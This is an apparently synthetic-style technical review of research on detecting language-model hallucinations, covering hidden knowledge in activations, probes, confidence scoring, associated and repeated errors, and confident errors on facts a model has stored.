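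### Knowledge that a model encodes but does not express

If a model's activations can show that its answer is wrong, they may also favour the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise by measuring knowledge of a fact as the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

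The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had a language model mark them against the reference answer. They added the reference answer if it had never come up. The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions. The external methods were the probability of the answer, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and P(True).

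The probe ranked answers better than the best external method in all twelve combinations of model and relation, with an average relative gain of 40%. The gain was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well for Llama.

One of their examples looks very much like a memorised false answer. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, Gemma gave BMW a probability of 0.76 and Volvo 0.01. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the model had applied a true association to the wrong subject. P(True) gave "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same score of 0.98. The probe scored both correct answers above all four wrong ones, giving 0.47 to Volvo Buses, 0.08 to Volvo and 0.02 to BMW. This is about the best evidence there could be for the view, since the output strongly favoured the error and the activations did not. It also shows that ranking answers correctly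 is different from judging one alone, because a detector that rejected everything below 0.5 would have flagged both correct answers as well as BMW.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Some of these results may be luck, because with only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a correct answer added to the list would rank first one time in five by chance. The practical gain was modest because a probe can only choose among the answers that the model produces. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the missing correct answers to the list would have raised it to 32.0%.

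The comparison is also uneven because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers but used the external methods as they were, so some of the 40% could reflect the training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compares the two kinds of signal more evenly, by training one detector on a combination of output signals and another on those signals plus the activations. Adding the activations raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the output signals were already close to perfect, it added less than 0.005 for either model. All four gains were statistically reliable, so the activations do contain extra information, but much of the information a probe uses is also available from the output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language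 Models* (2026) reports that, in small models, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

Estimates drawn from a model's activations may improve most on its written answers when the facts are rare. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, particularly for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

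### Why models seldom admit doubt

Models may carry signs of uncertainty, but they seldom express it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech blame this on the way developers grade models.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model pretrained to match the statistics of its training text must make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. They prove that its error rate will be at least about the share of such facts that appear only once in training, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score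 than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They therefore propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

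which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should expect to lose a point by answering, and one that is 95% sure should expect to gain half a point. Kalai and colleagues want these rules in the main benchmarks, because a few specialised tests of hallucination can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

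There is evidence that models can learn to act on their own chances of success. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for correctly predicting whether they could solve a problem or should pass it on. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score for these decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.80 without reducing its ability to solve the problems. The trained model scored slightly higher than agreement among five sampled answers (0.78), token probability (0.76) and semantic entropy (0.75), and it did so without first writing out a solution. Prompting alone had not worked because the untrained models overestimated their abilities.

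The proposal assumes that a model is less confident when it is wrong. In the formula, *p* is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, and the model declines to answer only if *p* is below the target. If a model is 95% confident that Obama was born in Chicago, it should answer under a target of 0.9, and it will lose 9 points. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence.

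Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", that models copy errors from their training text. They do not treat the problem formally, and their proofs assume that the text contains no errors. Penalising confident errors heavily could correct them on any question that someone grades. On all other questions, the model can learn to withhold a false answer only if something in its computation distinguishes confident errors from confident truths.

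## The view that these signals track recall and not truth

Cheang and colleagues argue that detectors mostly pick up whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. Guesses are easy to spot because they lack that support. But a confident error that comes from a strong learned association has as much support as a confident correct answer, so very little in the model's computation distinguishes the two.

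*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), the first version of a paper by Cheang and colleagues, concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states", meaning their internal activations. In their July 2026 revision, they claimed only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The difference matters because even a weak trace of truth could be useful to a detector.

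### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts each, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Every prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so their example of Obama's birthplace was not one of the test questions. Llama answered 3,506 prompts correctly and 8,787 wrongly.

To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens, so that the prediction could not use anything the model had stored about that person. They then measured how far the probabilities of the next token had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

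JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2.

Here *P* is the original distribution, *Q* is the distribution with the subject blocked, and the sums run over all tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

Suppose a model gives ten names a probability of 0.1 each without the subject. If it gave one name 0.91 and the others 0.01 each with the subject, the divergence is 0.55, and the answer depended heavily on the subject. If it gave one name 0.28 and the others 0.08 each, the divergence is only 0.04, and the answer hardly depended on the subject.

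Errors with a divergence above the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors, or 16% of its errors, and 7,381 unassociated ones.

### Associated errors resemble correct answers inside the model

Cheang and colleagues then disrupted each step of recall in turn. They corrupted the representations of the subject's tokens, blocked attention from the subject to the last token in windows of five layers, and corrupted the representation of the last token. The layers that mattered most for correct answers also mattered most for associated errors. The same disruptions had much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

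Other measurements followed the same pattern. Subject representations were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors.

The researchers compared the directions of the last-token representations within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two representations that point the same way. In the early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 for all three groups because the prompts share most of their words. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Information about a particular person pushes the representation in a direction specific to that person. When there is little such information, the representation stays close to those of other prompts with the same wording, so unassociated errors form a cluster that a probe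 can easily find.

Associated errors don't form such a cluster. On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation from correct answers was 0.40 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors. A linear probe could still detect associated errors, because two groups that overlap almost completely in overall distance can differ along one direction, and the probe needs only that difference.

### What the overlap does to a detector

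The probes did worse on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC scores on Llama for the probes and for three signals that need no access to activations.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's tokens | 0.65 | 0.91 |
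| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. In these prompts the relation comes before the name, unlike in the Obama examples, so the subject's tokens can carry information about the question.

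Page views don't help detect associated errors because those errors occur on the same popular subjects as correct answers. Among the least-viewed subjects, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors seem to become more common with popularity mainly because the model recalls more answers about popular subjects. In both groups, associated errors made up about a fifth of all recalled answers, counting both correct answers and associated errors as recalled.

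Of 1,000 answers about popular subjects, 520 would be correct, 140 would be associated errors and 340 would be unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues report results for the last-token probe at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe trained on associated errors had a sensitivity (the share of errors it catches) of 0.601 and a specificity (the share of correct answers it does not flag) of 0.679. It would catch about 84 of the 140 associated errors (0.601 × 140) and wrongly flag about 167 of the 520 correct answers (0.321 × 520).

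| Threshold | Associated errors caught, of 140 | Correct answers flagged, of 520 | Errors as a share of these flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98 | 217 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 84 | 167 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 61 | 119 | 34% |

Random flagging of these 660 answers would be right 21% of the time, so the probe does help. But a stricter threshold barely improves its precision, because it removes correct flags and false alarms in almost equal proportion. Even the probe's most confident flags are wrong about two times in three. The probe trained on unassociated errors is far better. At a threshold of 0.5, it would catch 295 of the 340 guesses and flag only 39 correct answers.

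These counts assume that the probes work as well on popular subjects as on the whole test set. They also treat the two probes separately, whereas a real detector would have to handle both kinds of error without labels to distinguish them. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two, performance on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

### Training the model to refuse

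If the two kinds of error differ inside the model, training should affect them differently. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama, each on 1,000 prompts with a refusal as the target and 1,000 with the model's own correct answer. The refusals replaced unassociated errors in one version and associated errors in the other.

The first version refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. It also refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate associated errors from correct answers. The second version, which had trained on associated errors, refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

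The first version would leave 367 correct answers, 101 associated errors and 61 unassociated errors from the same 1,000 answers. Errors would fall from 480 to 162, but the share that are associated errors, the hardest kind to detect, would rise from 29% to 62%.

The 33% does not mean that a model can't learn to withhold such answers. The training was light, making one pass over 2,000 examples and adjusting only a small set of added weights. Xu and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to decline most of the questions behind its confident errors, though it then declined more than half of all questions. The difficulty in both studies is getting the model to withhold these errors without also withholding correct answers.

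### Invented people with predictable surnames

Cheang and colleagues had to infer which errors came from associations. In the surname study mentioned earlier (*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*), Wang, Dong and colleagues instead put the associations into the training data and controlled their strength.

The researchers generated 20,000 invented people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. A probability, *ρ*, set how strongly surnames predicted these attributes. With probability *ρ*, a person received the value tied to their surname, and otherwise a value drawn at random from all the possibilities. Models similar to GPT-2 were trained on 50 descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people, and then on questions and answers covering half of those people.

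If there are *K* possible cities, a person's birthplace matches the one tied to the surname with probability *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*. With 100 cities and *ρ* = 0, this probability is 1%, so a model that has learned the pattern correctly should be very unsure where a stranger was born. With *ρ* = 0.9, the probability is 90.1%, and the model should name the surname's city with about 90% confidence. For a person whose profile it has memorised, its confidence should be close to 100% in both cases. The difference in confidence between a memorised person and a stranger therefore shrinks from 99 percentage points to about 10.

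Wang and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell the two apart. They asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training data and of strangers they created by changing those people's middle names. Some detectors worked well at *ρ* = 0, but the measures based on output probabilities and the linear probes got much worse as *ρ* rose. The same happened when they trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights, on the invented people.

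In this test, every answer about a stranger counts as a hallucination because the person doesn't exist. The detectors therefore had to separate known people from unknown ones rather than true answers from false ones. If a stranger with a predictable surname were real, the model's answer would be right about nine times in ten, and its high confidence would be justified. The experiment shows that an inference from a strong pattern can look like a memory of the individual, but it does not test whether a detector could pick out the one inference in ten that is wrong.

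The patterns also interfered with refusal training. Wang and colleagues added training questions about unseen people with the answer "I don't know", then tested models with 100 million to 1 billion weights on 5,000 known people and 5,000 new strangers. As *ρ* rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and answered fewer questions correctly about people they had studied. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from refusing to answer about known people. Larger models did no better. Learning not to guess one attribute of strangers, such as their birthplace, also didn't stop a model from guessing another, such as their employer.

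### The same pattern in larger models

Nobody controls *ρ* in real training text, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and took each model's most common answer to each question over ten runs. They measured how often the names and terms in the question appeared in the same articles as those in the answer. If *A* is the set of articles that mention those in the question and *B* is the set that mention those in the answer, the score is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the share of these articles that mention both.

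One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on a general link between computer scientists and the association instead of recalling the fact about Adve.

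The researchers divided the questions into five groups by overlap. For GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, stated confidence and agreement between runs both rose with the overlap. This evidence is limited because the averages appear to cover all answers, and correct answers may also be more common where the overlap is high. The detector results are more informative because AUROC compares right and wrong answers within each group. Wang and colleagues could run the full set of detectors, including probes, only on the two smaller open models. Every detector got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest overlap.

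### Why a learner that generalises must be confident

To explain why this happens, Wang and colleagues also prove a result about kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the values at training points, giving more weight to more similar points. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression, so it serves as a simplified stand-in for a language model.

In the proof, each fact is a point *x* on a sphere with a label *y* of +1 or −1. In one region of the sphere, the position predicts the label 99% of the time, as a strongly predictive surname might. In the other, noisy region, the label is a coin toss, so the only way to get it right is to memorise it. The method looks for the function *f* that minimises

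(1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*f*‖²,

where the first term is the average error on the *N* training facts and the second penalises complicated functions. The sign of *f*(*x*) is the answer and its size, |*f*(*x*)|, is the confidence. The detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a threshold *τ*.

A function minimises squared error by predicting the average label at each point. In the predictable region, this average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, or −0.98 where −1 is the usual label. In the noisy region, it is 0. The table shows the confidence that three types of learner approach as the training set grows.

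| Learner | Memorised fact, noisy region | Unseen fact, noisy region | Unseen fact, predictable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a fixed penalty *λ* | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| No penalty, treats only near-identical points as similar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty, fits every training fact and still generalises | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

The first learner picks up the pattern but can't remember exceptions. The second remembers everything and has no confidence in anything else, which makes detection trivial, but it has learned nothing it can apply to a new case. The third is the most like a language model because it both memorises and generalises. This third learner is also confident about facts it has never seen, if they lie in the predictable region.

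Suppose this third learner answers 1,000 unseen questions from the predictable region. It follows the pattern every time with a confidence of about 0.98 and is wrong on the roughly ten exceptions. Any confidence threshold that flags those ten also flags the other 990. The learner has no information about the individual exceptions, so it can't assign lower confidence to them alone.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's conclusion that detection methods "fundamentally fail". It covers only thresholds below 0.98. In this idealised setting, the third learner has confidence of exactly 1 on memorised facts, so a threshold of 0.99 would still separate them from unseen ones, though such a small margin would be hard to rely on in practice. The theorem also applies only to confidence in the output. A probe can use other information in the activations, and the proof does not rule out a useful signal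 there.

The proof also assumes that the model has never seen the exception. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace has almost certainly read about Honolulu many times.

### Whether the sorting rule creates the result

In Cheang and colleagues' study, the last-token probe still did better than chance on associated errors, scoring 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) against a chance level of 0.5. Someone who thinks these signals track truth could say that this is the trace of truth that the first version of the paper denied. The result may equally come from how the researchers sorted the errors.

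Every associated error has a divergence above the average for correct answers. If about half of the correct answers fall below that average, a probe could partly separate the two groups without any information about truth, by scoring answers with larger divergences as more likely to be wrong. It would rank every associated error above the lower half of the correct answers. It would do no better than chance against the upper half, assuming the divergences of the errors and of those correct answers are similarly distributed. Its AUROC would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, which is higher than the real probe's 0.69.

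The same rule probably makes output probability look less useful than it is. In the earlier example with ten names, the confident answer had a divergence of 0.55 and the unsure one 0.04. A rule that keeps only errors with a large divergence therefore tends to keep the ones in which the model is most confident, so the probability of the answer doesn't reveal them.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the importance of attention for associated errors is expected, given how they sorted the errors, and they offer the experiments on the subject's tokens and the last token as independent support. The experiment on the subject's tokens isn't very independent, because what a model has stored there can affect its prediction only through attention from later tokens, which is the route that the sorting rule blocks. Corrupting the last token is a better check, but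 its effect will also tend to be larger when the original answer was confident.

Some selection is still reasonable, because a test of whether probes can detect truth separately from recall should use errors that involve as much recall as the correct answers. A fairer test would pair each associated error with a correct answer of equal divergence before training the probes. A score clearly above 0.5 would then show that the probes detect something besides dependence on the subject. Until someone runs that test, the score of 0.69 doesn't support either view.

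### Evidence from other studies

Two studies that don't use this sorting rule also support Cheang and colleagues' conclusion. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, applied four uncertainty-based detectors to 16 models. They compared average scores for correct and incorrect answers, and for answers that stayed the same under different prompts and answers that changed. Across three benchmarks, the scores differed significantly by consistency in 11 of 12 comparisons and by correctness in 6. None of those 6 was on TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable across prompts.

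Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors measure consistency and not correctness. That is too strong as a general statement, because six of the twelve differences were significant, but the TruthfulQA result fits it well. They compared only averages, which may hide some predictive power, and they didn't test probes.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes to separate real Polish people and places from invented ones, using activations from just before the model answered. The probes worked in all four model families tested. In Gemma-4-12B, weakening the familiarity signal raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and strengthening it lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. Like the recognition signals in *Do I Know This Entity?*, this signal tracks familiarity, so it will not stop a model from giving a wrong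 answer about a familiar person.

But Brzezinka also found that detectors applied after the model had answered were better at predicting errors, on average, than those applied before. The answer seems to provide information beyond the model's familiarity with the subject. Cheang and colleagues' three probes depended on a few choices, such as reading the last token only at the final layer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had found their best results in a middle layer.

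This view may also not hold for larger models. The two main studies measured internal activations only in models with at most about 30 billion weights, and Cheang and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion. The only measurements for GPT-5 are of stated confidence and agreement between runs. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues described earlier, the most capable models often failed to recall facts they had stored, especially facts about obscure subjects. When a question reversed the usual order of a fact, models struggled to produce the answer, but they could pick it out from a list as well as they could for questions in the usual order. A model that has stored the right answer and can recognise it could use it to check a wrong one.

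### The reply from the opposing view

The best reply to Cheang and colleagues relies on that possibility. In the hidden-knowledge experiments described earlier, Gekhman and colleagues compared several answers to the same question. Their probe scored Volvo above BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58. Familiarity with the subject could not explain this, because the subject was the same for both answers. How strongly the model favoured each answer could not explain it either, because its output strongly favoured BMW. The activations must have contained some information about which answer was right.

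This is compatible with the recall view, because the probe may have found a second, weaker memory that links the B58 to Volvo, in which case it is still detecting what the model has stored. If so, the two views differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Under both, a detector can find an error when the model has also stored the truth, but they differ on how often the stored truth produces a signal the detector can use.

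Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, try to bring out that trace by changing the question. In one example, a model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with a group called the All-Stars. The description rules out Clapton, but the model still chooses him, perhaps because its training text linked him more strongly with Warner Bros.

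Tong and colleagues found strong associations behind both right and wrong answers, as Cheang and colleagues would expect. Neutralising a keyword moved the model's preference by 0.45 on average when its answer was wrong and by 0.50 when it was right, so the strength of an association was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The direction of the change was more useful. When they removed the most influential keyword and let the model answer again, it often moved from a wrong answer to the correct one, because the misleading association no longer hid it, but if its first answer was right, it usually became undecided. Detection based on this difference reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions where separate checks showed that the model had the relevant facts.

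This is much better than 0.69, but the test was also easier. The questions offered two candidates and described a person by several attributes, so a question still made sense with one attribute removed. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the misleading association comes from the name itself, which can't be removed because the prompt would no longer identify anyone.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), which covers financial questions, also supports the opposing view. It reports that when all of a model's sampled answers agreed, a probe detected some kinds of error with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for signals from the output. Probes can therefore find errors that the output does not reveal. However, the advantage was largest for computation and sign errors, and a slip in arithmetic may leave traces that a recalled falsehood does not.

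None of these replies helps when the falsehood is all the model has stored. If a model had learned only the claim that Obama was born in Kenya, it would have no memory of Honolulu for a probe or a changed question to uncover. Tong and colleagues treat such "wrong knowledge" as a separate category of error and recommend checking those answers against outside evidence.

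## How detectors perform on errors that a model repeats

Errors that a model repeats can directly test whether its signals show that its answers are true or mainly reflect recall. If they show truth, a detector should still work when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, but it should do little better than chance if they mainly reflect recall, because a model that repeats an answer is usually drawing on something it has learned. Several groups have scored detectors separately on repeated and varying errors, and their results fall between these two predictions.

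### Every type of detector does worse

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all match the greedy one in meaning. A single different answer makes an error inconsistent, so the inconsistent errors include both wild guesses and errors that the model repeats in 14 of the 15 samples.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA), but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the total as models grow. For example, if a small model makes 100 repeated and 300 inconsistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the repeated share rises from 25% to 50%.

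Even if a larger model has as many repeated errors as a smaller one, they may not be the same errors. Larger models often put more probability on a single answer, so some errors that a small model makes only occasionally may become repeated ones in a larger model, while other repeated errors disappear.

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and question set, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. To compare detectors fairly, they used equal numbers of errors in the two sets and the same number of correct answers for training. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ and the range across four models and both question sets.

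| Detector | Llama on SciQ, repeated errors | Llama on SciQ, varying errors | All settings, repeated errors | All settings, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
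| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on varying errors, but it was no better than guessing on repeated errors. The probes were also less accurate on repeated errors, but stayed well above chance even when the test questions came from a different set. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations may not contain enough information to detect such errors, so they add a probe on a second model.

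### How much of the drop follows from the definition

Semantic entropy could hardly have scored well on this test, because it is zero, the lowest possible suspicion score, when all of a model's samples have the same meaning. A repeated error therefore ranks below every correct answer whose samples vary and ties with every correct answer whose samples agree. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is *f*/2, where *f* is the share of correct answers with zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. Llama's score of 0.46 is what this formula gives if the samples agreed for 92% of its correct answers. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, so the entropy of some repeated errors was not exactly zero. The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 confirms that semantic entropy can't find errors when the samples agree, which was already clear from its definition.

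In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers to each question from each of four models and called an error repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched. For example, one model said all three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. A score based on disagreement between the answers had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones. To check how circular this comparison was, they correlated the score with the measure used to sort the errors. The correlation was between −0.94 and −1.00, so they don't treat the gap as independent evidence.

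They then kept the sorting of errors fixed and changed the detector. When they compared the words of the full responses instead of the extracted answers, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29. Because the sorting and the scores still relied on the same samples, they sorted one model's errors with nine samples and scored them with nine others. The gap in the word-based score was 0.31 on TriviaQA but 0.07 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. This test still isn't fully independent, because a model that repeats itself in nine samples will usually do so in the next nine.

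In the cleanest test, Darshan and colleagues trained a detector that used a single run instead of comparing samples. They tested it on two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, which are diffusion language models and produce an answer by filling in masked tokens over many steps rather than writing from left to right. The detector used when the answer's tokens became fixed and how confident the model was at that point. It scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors and 0.64 to 0.89 on varying ones. The gap was between 0.04 and 0.16 and was statistically significant in four of six tests.

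Tan and colleagues' probes show a similar gap, between 0.06 and 0.18. Selection could also explain part of their result, because every repeated error in their test set came with unanimous samples, and a probe could learn to treat unanimity as a sign of error. But on SciQ with Llama, reversing the semantic entropy score gives only 0.54, far below the probe's 0.79, so this shortcut explains little of the probe's success. It could explain more for Mistral on SciQ, where the reversed score is 0.64 and the probe's is 0.77.

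Repeated errors are still harder to detect when the circularity is removed, but AUROC is only about 0.1 lower for them, not 0.4. This counts against the strongest form of the recall view, which predicts almost no signal.

Darshan and colleagues also found that the popularity of a question's subject did not predict which errors a model repeats (AUROC 0.41). In Cheang and colleagues' study, described in the previous section, errors driven by associations were more common on popular subjects. Repeated errors and errors driven by associations overlap, but findings about one don't necessarily apply to the other.

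### How common repeated errors are

Estimates of how many errors a model repeats depend heavily on the definition of a repeated error. Under the rule that two of three answers must match, 62 to 67% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors counted as repeated. When Darshan and colleagues required matching answers to imply each other, the share fell to between 37 and 56%. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on a different question set, about 12% of the errors of a similar model, Llama 3 8B, were identical across ten samples.

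Under the looser rule, Dream repeated 16 to 30% of its errors, compared with 59 to 77% for Qwen and 65 to 77% for LLaDA. Not all repeated errors are false claims. In one example, Llama answered three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion, and the scoring counted this as a repeated error.

Diversity-oriented fine-tuning trains a model to vary its answers when it is uncertain, which is meant to make repeated errors detectable. This could help if the model has other candidate answers that don't appear in its usual samples. If the false answer is the only one the model has learned, the training can't help unless it also makes the model less consistent about true answers.

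### A signal from brittle memories

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) look for a difference in how a model stores true and false answers. They suppose that a model usually learns a true fact from many different passages of training text, so a small disturbance to the model has little effect on its answer. A false answer memorised from a few noisy passages should be more fragile.

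Their method first finds the main name or other entity in the model's answer. It then computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight in the model's last layer would affect the probability of that entity. Next, it adds random noise to the numerical form of the question and computes the gradient again. If *g* is the original gradient and *g*′ the new one, the suspicion score is

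*S* = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′)),

where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the gradient and the cosine is 1 when both gradients point the same way. The score is high when the gradient is large and the noise turns it sharply.

Liew and colleagues tested their detection method on questions where five samples at temperature 1 largely agreed, so the correct answers were as consistent as the wrong ones. This is a fairer comparison than one that selects only the errors for consistency. Their method scored 0.70 to 0.78 across two Llama models and three question sets, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy.

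The method beat the best rival by about 0.12 for both models on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia passages, but its lead was never more than 0.03 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The gradient is smaller when the model gives the entity a higher probability, so the score partly measures the model's ordinary confidence.

The method also measures how firmly a model has stored an answer, not whether the answer is true. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag rare true facts, because models tend to memorise those from a few passages too. It seems just as likely to miss common misconceptions, which appear in many different passages and so should be as robust as true facts. The result therefore fits the recall view better than it first appears to.

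### Confident errors when the right answer is stored

None of these tests checks whether the model had the right answer available. Simhi and colleagues check this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, their paper on CHOKE errors, and more fully in *HACK*.

*HACK* counts a model as knowing an answer if it answers correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. The three models that Simhi and colleagues tested met this standard on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions. They gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to fewer than 6% of questions.

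Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again under different prompts. In some prompts they asked for accuracy, in some they imitated a hesitant user, and in others they described a student who only needed to pass a test. The models now got 4 to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7 to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Mistral, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but placed it in the Pacific when asked for replies grounded in facts.

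To check that the right answers really were stored, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers. They averaged the activations for correct answers, *F*, and for wrong answers, *H*, and shifted each new activation *E* along the difference:

*E*′ = *E* + *α*(*F* − *H*),

where *α* sets the strength of the shift. They applied this to the 48 attention heads (components of the attention sublayers) that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Since steering adds no facts about the question, it should help only if the model can already produce the answer.

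On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, and 5 to 7% of those they made without knowing it. The difference supports sorting errors into these two kinds, although steering left most of the first kind uncorrected. The difference may also have a simpler explanation. A change of prompt had caused the errors on known questions, so slight steering could restore the model's earlier right answer, whereas the model had no earlier right answer to the other questions.

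Simhi and colleagues report that when a changed prompt led models to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer, 9 to 43% of those errors were highly certain. On Natural Questions, Mistral could answer 31% of the questions but got about 9% of those wrong under realistic prompts, and about 40% of these errors were certain as measured by token probability. These certain errors make up roughly 1% of all the questions, and about 0.6% on TriviaQA.

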